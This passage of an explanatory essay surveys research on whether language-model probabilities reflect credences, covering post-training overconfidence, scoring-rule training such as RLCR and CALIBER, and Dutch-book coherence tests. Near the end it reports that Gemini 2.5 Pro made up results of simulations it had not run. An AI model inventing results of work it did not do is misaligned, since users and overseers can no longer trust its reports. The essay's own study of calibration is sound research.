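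They trained simple linear classifiers to predict the larger model's certainty from the small model's internal states. To stop the classifiers from relying on the small model's uncertainty, they compared only tokens on which its entropy was similar (between 2 and 3 bits, for example). On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training, a classifier for LLaMA 7B reached an AUROC of 0.93 at predicting whether the 65-billion-parameter model would be nearly certain, compared with 0.54 for the best cut-off on the small model's entropy. A classifier trained only on Wikipedia, with labels from the 30-billion-parameter model, scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on a question-and-answer site.

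So the small model's internal states contain information about whether a question has one knowable answer that its output entropy alone doesn't contain. But these scores leave out tokens on which the larger model was moderately certain, and including them lowered the AUROC to about 0.83. Near-certainty is also rare in ordinary text, and a version that estimated the larger model's entropy directly found only 14% of the tokens on which that entropy was below 1 bit.

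Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared models of the same size, most of which differed only in their random starting point or the order of their training data. At the larger sizes, disagreement between these models was better than entropy or a linear classifier at ranking contexts by how far a model's predictions were from those of a larger reference model.

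Disagreement between models still misses anything they all fail to learn, which was also the weakness of the eight networks in the image experiment. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that even at a trillion parameters, disagreement would account for only 13% to 33% of the avoidable loss, depending on the family of models. These figures extrapolate well beyond the models tested and depend on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text can be. Splitting one partly trained model into several copies takes less compute than training each model separately, but copies that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement.

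The comparison also uses a larger model as a proxy for full knowledge, so it misses ignorance that both models share. If neither model can give the population of a district in Yemen, the comparison treats the uncertainty as aleatoric, though the district has a definite population. Similarly, when the writer has seen the coin land, the larger model has no information about the result either, so it also gives "heads" 0.70 and the comparison detects no ignorance. Pair prediction does detect it, because two writers who watched the same toss will report the same result.

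Johnson and colleagues tested a situation like this with a simulated frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts in the training data always knew where the patch was, but it was visible to the model only half the time. When the patch was hidden, filtering by *C* rejected the shortcuts across the ice, so the model took a path around the lake. Pair prediction is therefore more useful for someone who wants a credence about the coin or the ice.

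### From ignorance to a credence

*C* equals the model's credence in Canberra in both cases, but it isn't a credence in general. Suppose the remaining 0.20 in case A is all on "Sydney". Since the model knows what share of writers will make this mistake, an earlier answer of "Sydney" doesn't change its prediction, and *C* for "Sydney" is 0.20/0.20 = 1. Nobody can coherently be certain of both Canberra and Sydney. Johnson and colleagues prove that *C* limits how often a model gives answers that no writer would give. In their experiment with π, the writers never said anything false, so this also limited false answers. But if a question has a popular misconception, *C* for that misconception could be 1.

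The derivation of $C=k$ assumed that writers never give the answer when it is wrong. The careless quiz players break this assumption, because they write "Canberra" with probability 0.38 if it is the capital and 0.20 if it isn't. If the model's credence is 0.80, its raw probability for "Canberra" is 0.34, which is much too low, and the corrected value *C* is 0.96, which is too high.

We can do better by combining the correction with a named expert. Suppose the prompt says that two geographers will answer independently, and that each one jokes or dodges the question 10% of the time but never seriously names the wrong city. If the jokes never name Canberra, a model with a credence of 0.80 that Canberra is the capital should give "Canberra" a probability of 0.72 as the first answer, and 0.90 as the second answer once the first geographer has said it. *C* is then 0.72/0.90, or 0.80. The two predictions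 about writers yield the model's credence about Australia, provided that the model predicts pairs of answers well and doesn't blindly copy the first answer.

That credence can still be badly wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets, when all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. Asking again won't expose such mistakes. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 even when predicting what geographers would write, *C* is at least 0.99, and the model has most likely learned the wrong capital for Australia.

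## What post-training does to the probabilities, and asking for a stated number instead

An assistant may assign "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 when everything it has learned about Australia supports only 0.70. Training on rewards can create such a gap even when the training works as intended, because a reward depends only on which answer the model gave, whereas log loss depends on how much probability the model assigned to the text that came next.

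### How a reward changes the number

Suppose a model's evidence supports a credence of 0.70 in Canberra and 0.30 in Sydney, and each correct answer earns 1 point. Writing "Canberra" then has an expected reward of 0.70, and writing "Sydney" has an expected reward of 0.30. As with the guess about the unseen coin, the best policy is to write "Canberra" every time.

Developers usually soften this pressure by charging the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the earlier probability of answer *y*, $\pi(y)$ the new one and $r(y)$ the expected reward. Training then tries to maximise

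$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of moving. To find the best π, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes these values add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

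$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Each new probability is proportional to the old one times $e^{r/\beta}$.

In the example, let the old probabilities also be 0.70 and 0.30, and let β be 0.1. The weights are $0.70\,e^{7}$, or about 768, for "Canberra" and $0.30\,e^{3}$, or about 6, for "Sydney". The new probability of "Canberra" is 768/774, or about 0.99, even though the model has learned nothing new about Australia.

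The reward can also be higher for a wrong answer. Suppose human raters score the answers, and 90% of them wrongly believe that the capital is Sydney. The expected rewards are then 0.10 for "Canberra" and 0.90 for "Sydney", and the same formula gives "Canberra" a probability below 0.001. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that the reward models used in this kind of training often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not the responses are correct.

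Kalai and colleagues have pointed out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, even when the guess has only a one-in-twenty chance of being right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training will keep damaging calibration as long as developers measure and reward only accuracy.

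### How much calibration suffers

GPT-4 is the best-known early example. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training improved the model's performance on measures of factuality but made its calibration worse. Researchers have since cited this result as a sign that improving a model's factuality does not necessarily improve its calibration.

The effect is large in more recent open models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual queries. Expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B. The base models each made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors, at most 0.5% of the queries, and usually gave their wrong answers low probabilities. The post-trained models often gave made-up answers a probability of 0.95 or more.

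Post-training changes a model's parameters and also introduces the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by giving post-trained models the plain prompt they had used for the base models, and then the same MMLU questions in chat format. These are the ECEs for three of their six models, counting all four options:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
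|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 13.1 percentage points across all six models, though the increase varied widely between them. The chat format added another 2.7 points. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the chat format.

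For open-ended questions, Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models weren't reliably calibrated in any style of answer, even the short direct answers on which base models did well. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which their theory about the log loss doesn't cover. Tan and colleagues tested Olmo 2, whose developers publish the model after each stage of post-training. On trivia questions, it was worse calibrated than the base model after every stage, including supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the log loss. Reinforcement learning therefore can't be the only cause. One explanation they cite is overlap between the fine-tuning examples and the pretraining text, which presumably lets a model become surer of answers without learning anything new.

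*Certain but not Probable?* tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on games of chance and found that their token probabilities didn't match the theoretical ones, whether or not the prompt spelled out the odds, for instance by calling a six-sided die fair. The reward formula suggests why post-training wouldn't fix this. If raters accept any number from one to six, all six have the same expected reward, and the formula leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the base model.

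### Undoing the change

If rewards only sharpen the probabilities, a higher temperature might restore them. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022 on assistants they had trained with human feedback. The assistants looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

The reward formula shows how one temperature could work for many questions. The table assumes that there are two possible answers and that each answer's old probability and expected reward both equal the credence in it.

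| Credence | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 1/3 | β = 1/3, read at temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | above 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

For β = 1/3, a temperature of 2.5 recovers the mid-range credences almost exactly and makes the high ones slightly too low. (This β is only illustrative, since Kadavath and colleagues rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness rather than correct answers.) For β = 0.1, the temperature needs to be about 6. The right temperature depends on how hard the developers trained the model, which users usually don't know, so they have to fit it on questions with known answers.

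Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not fix. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) describes such a case in a Qwen model trained by on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from another model's scores on its own attempts. In the later part of the reasoning, token probabilities were higher for wrong solutions than for correct ones. Changing the temperature can shrink or widen this gap but can't reverse it. Other training methods in the study produced different patterns, and the paper concludes that post-training doesn't simply make confidence more or less reliable.

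Another solution is to score the assistant's answers with the base model's token probabilities, as Tan and colleagues do. On TriviaQA this lowered the ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo 2 7B. The results were weaker on SQuAD, where Llama's ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30. Tan and colleagues also describe an earlier method, limited to multiple-choice questions, that chooses a temperature for the assistant by matching its probabilities to the base model's. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the base model as a reference, but argues that correcting only the final probabilities ignores the changes post-training makes in a network's intermediate layers.

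The base model's number is a prediction about text, so all the earlier questions about writers apply to it. If the pretraining texts repeat a misconception, the base model will assign more probability to an assistant answer that repeats it.

Tan and colleagues also tested a version of the method that takes less computation. They trained a linear map from the assistant's final internal states to those of its base model, then computed the confidence from the mapped states, so they no longer needed to run the base model's earlier layers. Llama's ECE on TriviaQA was still only 0.04. The assistant's internal states evidently keep much of the information about which answers are doubtful, even though its output probabilities no longer show it.

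### Is overconfidence a category error?

Wagner and Abend would call most of these comparisons a category error, because a model trained to give the best response should concentrate its probability on its best guess. They count the overconfidence that many papers report as evidence for their account.

Wagner and Abend apply the same argument to a test of honesty from Yona, Aharoni and Geva's *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). The test splits a response into assertions and rates how decisively the model words each one. "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" is less decisive than a bare date. A response is faithful if the decisiveness of each assertion matches the model's "intrinsic confidence" in it, which Wagner and Abend describe as the probability of generating it.

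Their counterexample is a question about when someone called Mark Bils was born. One model answers "March 22, 1958", and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. Suppose the first model has a credence of 0.95 in this date, and the second has a credence of 0.40, which is higher than its credence in any other date. Both models will be right as often as possible if they give this date every time, so that their generation probabilities are near 1. The test then counts the second model's hedge as a fault, although readers need the hedge to know that the model is unsure.

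The best reply is to accept the counterexample but limit what follows from it. Training pushes probabilities up, so a high generation probability is weak evidence of a high credence, and a low one is more informative. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time after training with β = 0.1, the two-answer formula puts its credence at only about 0.52. A model that states such an answer without hedging sounds more confident than its credence warrants, and Yona and colleagues' test would correctly penalize it.

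We can check calibration against outcomes for any number that someone plans to use as a confidence score. A company that accepts every answer scored above 90% needs to know how many of those answers are wrong, whatever the developers were trying to achieve. If more are wrong than the scores imply, the scores are miscalibrated for that purpose, but they don't show on their own that the model overestimates its chances of being right.

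The evidence for Wagner and Abend's explanation is less decisive than they suggest. They say that phrasing a prompt as a question can by itself turn the task into guessing, where concentrated probabilities are best. But base models gave fairly well calibrated answers to the same MMLU questions in the same format. Their framework is consistent with this if the people who write exam answers know them, like someone who has seen the coin land. The overconfidence then has to come from post-training, and several other accounts also predict that, including ones based on reward models that score confident answers higher and on fine-tuning with familiar facts.

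### The assistant as the writer

After supervised fine-tuning, we can still read the probability as a prediction of what a writer would say, with the assistant as the writer, because the log loss rewards the model for matching example responses. The probability of "Canberra" then estimates how often the kind of assistant in those examples would write it.

Reward training is harder to fit into this picture. The model produces the responses itself, so there is no separate author whose text could prove its predictions wrong. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 and we sample at a temperature of 1, the assistant writes "Canberra" 99% of the time, and the same would hold for 0.70 or 0.20. The number is therefore correct by construction as a claim about what the assistant will write.

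A more substantive version makes a claim about what happens inside the network. One example is Marks and colleagues' account, in which the model simulates a character called the Assistant. If that character had a credence of 0.70 in "Canberra" and a habit of giving its best guess, it would write "Canberra" nearly every time. The account predicts that cues about who is speaking still matter after post-training, and models do give a higher P(True) to answers that appear in the assistant's messages.

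But the results for plain prompts in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment count against this account. If the overconfidence belonged to a character, removing the chat format should have restored much of the base model's calibration. It reversed only about a sixth of the increase in ECE. A defender can say that post-training makes the Assistant the default author of everything, even a bare list of exam questions. That may be true, but then we can no longer test whether the network represents a character by changing the prompt.

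A simpler description is that the probability has become a tendency to act. Wagner and Abend cite 2024 work arguing that training on human feedback turns language models from models of the world into agents. We can learn something about people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who always answers "Canberra" presumably thinks it the best answer available, but we can't tell from that choice whether their credence is 0.51 or 0.99.

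### Why a squared-error penalty works

We could ask for the credence itself, an approach Wagner and Abend call second-order prediction. This removes the conflict between being accurate and reporting uncertainty because, under a suitable scoring rule, someone who has to give a probability does best by giving the right one.

The squared error is suitable. Suppose a model has credence *k* in its answer and states the probability *s*. The penalty is $(1-s)^2$ if the answer is right and $s^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

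$$k(1-s)^2+(1-k)s^2=(s-k)^2+k(1-k)$$

The last term doesn't depend on *s*, and the squared term is zero only when *s* equals *k*. For a credence of 0.70, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

Not every plausible penalty has this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated number and the outcome, a model with a credence of 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. The model would learn to state 100% whenever its credence was above one half.

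*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) derives another suitable rule from the choice between answering and abstaining. Some users would accept an answer with a 60% chance of being right, while others need 99%. Averaged over all such thresholds, an answer with stated probability $s$ scores $s$ if it is correct and $s+\ln(1-s)$ if it is wrong. The paper proves that the expected score is highest when $s$ equals the true chance of being correct. The rule penalizes confident mistakes much more than squared error does. A wrong answer scores about −0.50 when stated at 70% and about −3.6 when stated at 99%.

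These results show what a penalty encourages, and they help only if developers train with one. Training that never scores an assistant's stated numbers does not specifically push them toward accuracy.

### What assistants state without such training

Early studies disagreed about how good stated probabilities were. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that assistants' stated probabilities were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues, also in 2023, found that stated probabilities tend to be too high, and suggested that models may be imitating the way people talk about their confidence.

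Tan and colleagues' 2026 comparison of three assistants on five sets of questions supports both findings. The assistant's stated probability had a lower ECE than its own token probabilities in 13 of the 15 cases. But the stated probability's ECE was never below 0.15, and the base model's token probabilities had a lower ECE in 14 of the 15 cases.

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models to state their confidence along with each answer. The larger models were nearly perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice medical questions. On SimpleQA's hard factual questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. So a stated number is least trustworthy when the model lacks the fact, which is when a user most needs a warning.

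A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated their authorship experiment with stated percentages, and the same answer received a percentage 18 points higher on average when it appeared as the assistant's own. With verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, the gap was 27 points. Both gaps are larger than the one for P(True). An easy precaution would be to put the assistant's answer in a user message before asking how likely it is to be correct.

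### Training on the penalty

In 2025 Damani and colleagues proposed Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which adds the squared-error penalty to the usual reward for a correct answer. The model writes its reasoning, its answer and then a probability that the answer is correct.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. A model scored only on the penalty could give an absurd answer, state 0% and lose nothing. If we add 1 point for a correct answer, a model that states its credence *k* truthfully can expect

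$$k-k(1-k)=k^2$$

This average reward grows with *k*, so the model should still choose its likeliest answer. In the example, "Canberra" with a stated 70% earns 0.49 on average, and "Sydney" with a stated 30% earns 0.09. The best policy is to write "Canberra" and state 70% every time, so it is not a mistake for the token probability of "Canberra" to go to 1 while the stated number stays at 70%.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, compared several methods of this kind, including their own version of RLCR, using the same models and training data. In their method, also called CALIBER, the model states two probabilities. Before reasoning, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training penalizes the difference between this estimate and the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and training penalizes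 the difference between this estimate and the result. The first target, which Kadavath and colleagues also used for P(IK), is the same for every attempt at a problem. The second is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if it is not.

They trained on maths problems with numerical answers. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, using the probability stated after the answer where there are two:

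| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these rewards | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| Correct answers only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.082 | 0.296 |

When the reward covered only correct answers, the stated probabilities became no better than guessing for telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. The penalty fixed this and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The maths figures may make the models look slightly better than they are, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report. The other two tests don't have this problem.

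In a larger model with 30 billion parameters, RLCR was almost as well calibrated on maths as CALIBER (an ECE of 0.029 against 0.022). The difference was bigger on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (0.130 against 0.025). Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, so that the earlier number had to predict the single answer and the later one the success rate. This made calibration worse for both sizes of model on all three tests outside maths. On maths, it made the larger model's calibration worse and the smaller model's slightly better.

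The stated number also changed in response to the model's own work. On the tests outside maths, the smaller CALIBER model raised its probability between the two estimates by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was correct, and lowered it by an average of 3.6 points when the answer was wrong. These changes are modest, but a model that only repeated its first estimate wouldn't make them.

Training on maths only partly improved the smaller CALIBER model's calibration on SimpleQA's factual questions. The model became less confident about facts it didn't know, but it still overestimated how often it was right. It answered only 5% of the questions correctly, and its ECE of 0.296 remains poor.

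### The calibrated imitator

A stated probability that passes all these tests could still express someone else's uncertainty, if the model is imitating a calibrated person. Lin and colleagues raised this objection in 2022 and designed an experiment to make imitation an unlikely explanation.

Lin, Hilton and Evans chose arithmetic because GPT-3's ability at it was so unlike a human's. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but struggled with questions as simple as 2 × 3 × 7, so a model that copied people's doubts would be sure of easy answers it got wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction questions, each labelled with a confidence, then tested it on other kinds of question. Some of these had many correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208.

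On the questions with several correct answers, the stated probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the token probability of the answer. Always stating the single probability that fit the training questions best gave 0.341. GPT-3 typically got 21% of the training questions right and 65% of the questions with several correct answers, so it had to become more confident on unfamiliar material to match its accuracy. Its confidence rose, but not enough. On multiplication and division, the stated probabilities did no better than the constant one, and the token probabilities did better than both.

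So GPT-3 wasn't copying human doubts, but it might have been using crude signs of difficulty, such as the number of digits. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to such signs, and it did worse than GPT-3 on both tests. Its error was much higher for multiplication and division (0.177 against GPT-3's 0.127) but only slightly higher for the questions with several answers (0.297 against 0.290). GPT-3's 0.290 was also higher than its error of 0.220 in the main results, which makes the case against crude signs weaker than it first appears.

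Training on these labels could teach a model another kind of imitation. Each label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question, so even "10 × 10 = 100" could be labelled with low confidence if GPT-3 was generally bad at two-digit multiplication. The model could be predicting what an examiner who had seen GPT-3's marks would say. Those estimates would be well calibrated and about GPT-3 rather than people, but they wouldn't be GPT-3's credences in its particular answers.

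Lin and colleagues think the model was expressing uncertainty it already had, though they call their evidence tentative. GPT-3 became almost as well calibrated with 50 examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning, and 50 examples seem too few to teach it what makes arithmetic hard. A simple classifier could also partly separate right answers from wrong ones using the internal representations of a related GPT-3 model that had not been trained to express confidence.

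*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model trained with rewards. Before training, the model mostly expressed high confidence whether it was right or wrong. Afterwards it made far fewer confident errors. The network changed mainly at a late stage of processing, where it turns its internal state into a stated confidence. The paper infers that the uncertainty signal was already present in the pretrained model and that training made the model better at putting it into words.

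Reward training also weakens the original objection, because the model has no calibrated person's numbers to copy. In RLCR and CALIBER, the reward for stating 70% depends on whether the answer was correct. A defender of the writer reading can still say that the training selects, from the characters the model could play, one whose stated confidence fits the model's record. But to play that character well, the model has to use whatever information it has about when its answers are right, which makes the character's uncertainty hard to distinguish from the model's own.

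We could distinguish an examiner's estimate from the model's own by changing what the model knows. After confidence training, we would teach the model the capitals of 50 obscure provinces, then ask about those provinces and 50 similar ones. An examiner who relied on the model's earlier results would give both groups the same low probability. If the model's stated probabilities rise only for the provinces it has just learned, they depend on what it knows now, and imitating such an examiner can't explain them.

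## Whether the numbers qualify as degrees of belief

Someone who is 82% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia should be 18% sure that it isn't. We can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent in this way without knowing whether the claim is true. If we ask the model whether the claim is true, and ask in a separate prompt whether its negation is true, the two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. Similarly, "the capital is Canberra" should not be assigned a higher probability than "the capital is Canberra or Sydney". And since Australia has only one capital, the probability of "Canberra or Sydney" should equal the sum of the probabilities of the two cities.

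Numbers that obey all such rules are *coherent*. The normalised bridge principle doesn't guarantee coherence, because it rescales the answers to each question separately.

### Two bets that always lose

Suppose a model gives 0.82 to the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia and 0.30 to its negation. If these are credences, 82 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is false. Someone who buys both tickets pays $1.12 and gets back $1 whether or not the claim is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Credences that add up to less than 1 also allow a Dutch book. Someone with credences of 0.11 and 0.42 would sell both tickets for a total of 53 cents and then have to pay out a dollar.

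*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who bets according to those probabilities. The size of the guaranteed loss therefore measures how badly the probabilities conflict, even if nobody places a bet.

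### Token and stated probabilities from the same model

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran the simplest check on both token probabilities and the probabilities a model writes out when asked. They gave Qwen3.8-27B 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In most items, the labels were that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that it did not, making 480 pairs of questions. They rescaled the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1.

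| | Token probabilities | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 196 | 10 |

In two out of five pairs, the token probabilities counted against both a statement and its negation. The average probability of the label meaning that one sentence follows from the other was 0.11 for the statement and only 0.42 for its negation. The probabilities were no more coherent on questions where the model was more confident.

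A tendency to give the best guess doesn't explain why the probabilities for a claim and its negation don't add up to 1. If a model has a credence of 0.40 in a label and always gives the likelier answer, it will say "no" to the claim and "yes" to the negation, so the probabilities of "yes" will still add up to 1. The tendency could help explain why the study's token probabilities for the three labels added up to 0.71 on average, because when three labels are equally likely, the best answer to each question is "no", which lowers the total.

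The two kinds of number erred in opposite directions, so at least one of them must inaccurately reflect whatever credences the model has. Some of the incoherence also comes from wording. "Not X" and "Y or Z" mean the same when exactly one of three labels applies, but their token probabilities differed by 0.11 on average. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that its developer trained to return probabilities instead of text. Its total probability for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14.

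### Checks on larger sets of claims

Some kinds of incoherence don't show up in claims and their negations. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models for stated probabilities about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They then combined the answers in sums that should come to zero, for example

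$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

All four models deviated from zero the way people do. The deviation was small when a sum had as many plus signs as minus signs, and it grew with each extra plus sign. Larger models deviated less.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory of human judgement. A person imagines a few cases, notes how often the event occurs in them, and combines this with a prior expectation that pulls the answer towards one half. Suppose the reported number is 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1. If the underlying probabilities are 0.30 for rain, 0.20 for cold without rain and 0.50 for either, the reports are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two reports add up to 0.60 rather than 0.50, so the reports are incoherent even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. The reports for rain and no rain are 0.34 and 0.66, which still add up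 to 1, so comparing a claim with its negation would not reveal the problem.

Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's returns over 60 days and asked them to state probabilities for the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be formed from those ranges, each in a separate session. They then used a computer to search for the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. Betting on each range separately and against the combination earned a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

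This profit is also the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the probability that changes most. Over 100 combinations of stock and date, it averaged 0.002 (0.2 percentage points) for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 (about 20 points) for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. A forecaster can be coherent without being accurate, for instance by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

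Even GPT-OSS became less coherent when the prompt contained a remark that should make no difference. Some remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. One of the worst was a note from the user that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The note accompanied every question, so a model that moved towards 70% for both an event and its opposite would contradict itself. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning also had a significant effect. Random sampling wasn't the main cause, since 95% of GPT-OSS's answers in the basic test were identical in all five runs.

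When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS's incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar drop with questions about future events, including political and economic ones. They describe the probabilities they study as explicitly stated, though their method also allows for token probabilities. For almost every combination of model and rule, answers from separate conversations allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

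When models give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 100% in the same conversation, this shows that they know the rules of probability. It is weaker evidence that they have stable credences, because a model that has just written 60% for the claim can subtract that from 100% to get its answer for the negation. A model that was only good at predicting what a sensible writer would say would do the same. Asking the questions in separate conversations is therefore a better test of whether a model has a single credence that it uses in all its answers.

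### Changing the numbers in response to evidence

Credences should also change in the right way. Evidence for a claim should raise the credence in it, evidence against the claim should lower it, and irrelevant information should leave it alone. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using stated probabilities, token probabilities and repeated sampling. Supporting passages raised confidence on all three measures. These are GPT-3.5's stated probabilities on science questions:

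| Passage before the question | Average stated probability | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 67% |
| Supporting | 0.94 | 84% |
| Conflicting with the right answer | 0.83 | 57% |
| Irrelevant | 0.71 | 53% |

The irrelevant passages lowered confidence more than the conflicting ones did. This is not necessarily irrational, because the probability is for whichever answer the model gives, and that answer can change with the passage. Irrelevant passages also led to more mistakes, so a lower number would be reasonable as an estimate of the model's chance of being right. Testing for a credence would require asking about the same answer under every condition.

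Filbry and colleagues gave models a task where the right response to evidence is known exactly. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave a starting probability for each class, the likely outcomes of each experiment and the results so far, and the model wrote out new probabilities. Models did this badly without reasoning, but recent models that reasoned first came very close to the exact answer given by Bayes' theorem. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations it hadn't run, but it did well once it could run code.

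A model can calculate the right answer from numbers in the prompt without having any credence of its own, much as a student can in an exam. A test based on twenty questions comes closer to measuring the model's own credences, because it compares the probabilities a model gives to different animals with those it gives to particular answers about them. When it used reasoning, Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

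### What incoherence shows

Suppose that 70% of the people who answer questions about Australia know that Canberra is the capital, 18% believe it isn't, and 12% say yes to anything. A perfect predictor of their answers gives "yes" a probability of 0.82 when the question is whether Canberra is the capital, and 0.30 when the question is whether it is not. Because these numbers add up to 1.12, they would allow a Dutch book (a set of bets that loses money whatever the truth is) if they were credences, but they are exactly right as predictions. After each question, the probabilities of all the possible next tokens still add up to 1. The two probabilities of "yes" describe how two different texts continue, so no rule of probability requires them to add up to 1.

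The probabilities of "yes" to a question and to its negation can fail to add up to 1 when some people's answers don't follow from their beliefs, as with people who say yes to anything, or when different people answer the two questions. For example, the plain question might appear mostly in school quizzes, and the negated one in lists of surprising facts where the answer is usually yes. Both probabilities could then be above one half. Disagreement alone doesn't have this effect, because if the same people answered both questions and each said yes to exactly one, the total would be 1 however much they disagreed.

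Incoherent numbers can't all be the credences of a perfectly rational thinker, but they could still be accurate predictions of what a writer would say. They could also be the credences of an imperfect thinker, as Hofweber and colleagues hold, since people have incoherent credences too.

Coherence doesn't establish the credence reading either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that many properties besides truth are coherent in the same way. For example, the probability that most people believe a claim and the probability that this isn't so also add up to 1. Using a method by Burns and colleagues, they trained small classifiers on the internal states of LLaMA 30B to assign two numbers that add up to 1 to each statement and its negation, without telling the classifiers which statements were true. At the network's last layer, the classifier's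 averages were 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, which add up to almost exactly 1. But it had mostly learned to detect the word "not", and it judged whether statements were true with only 55% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%.

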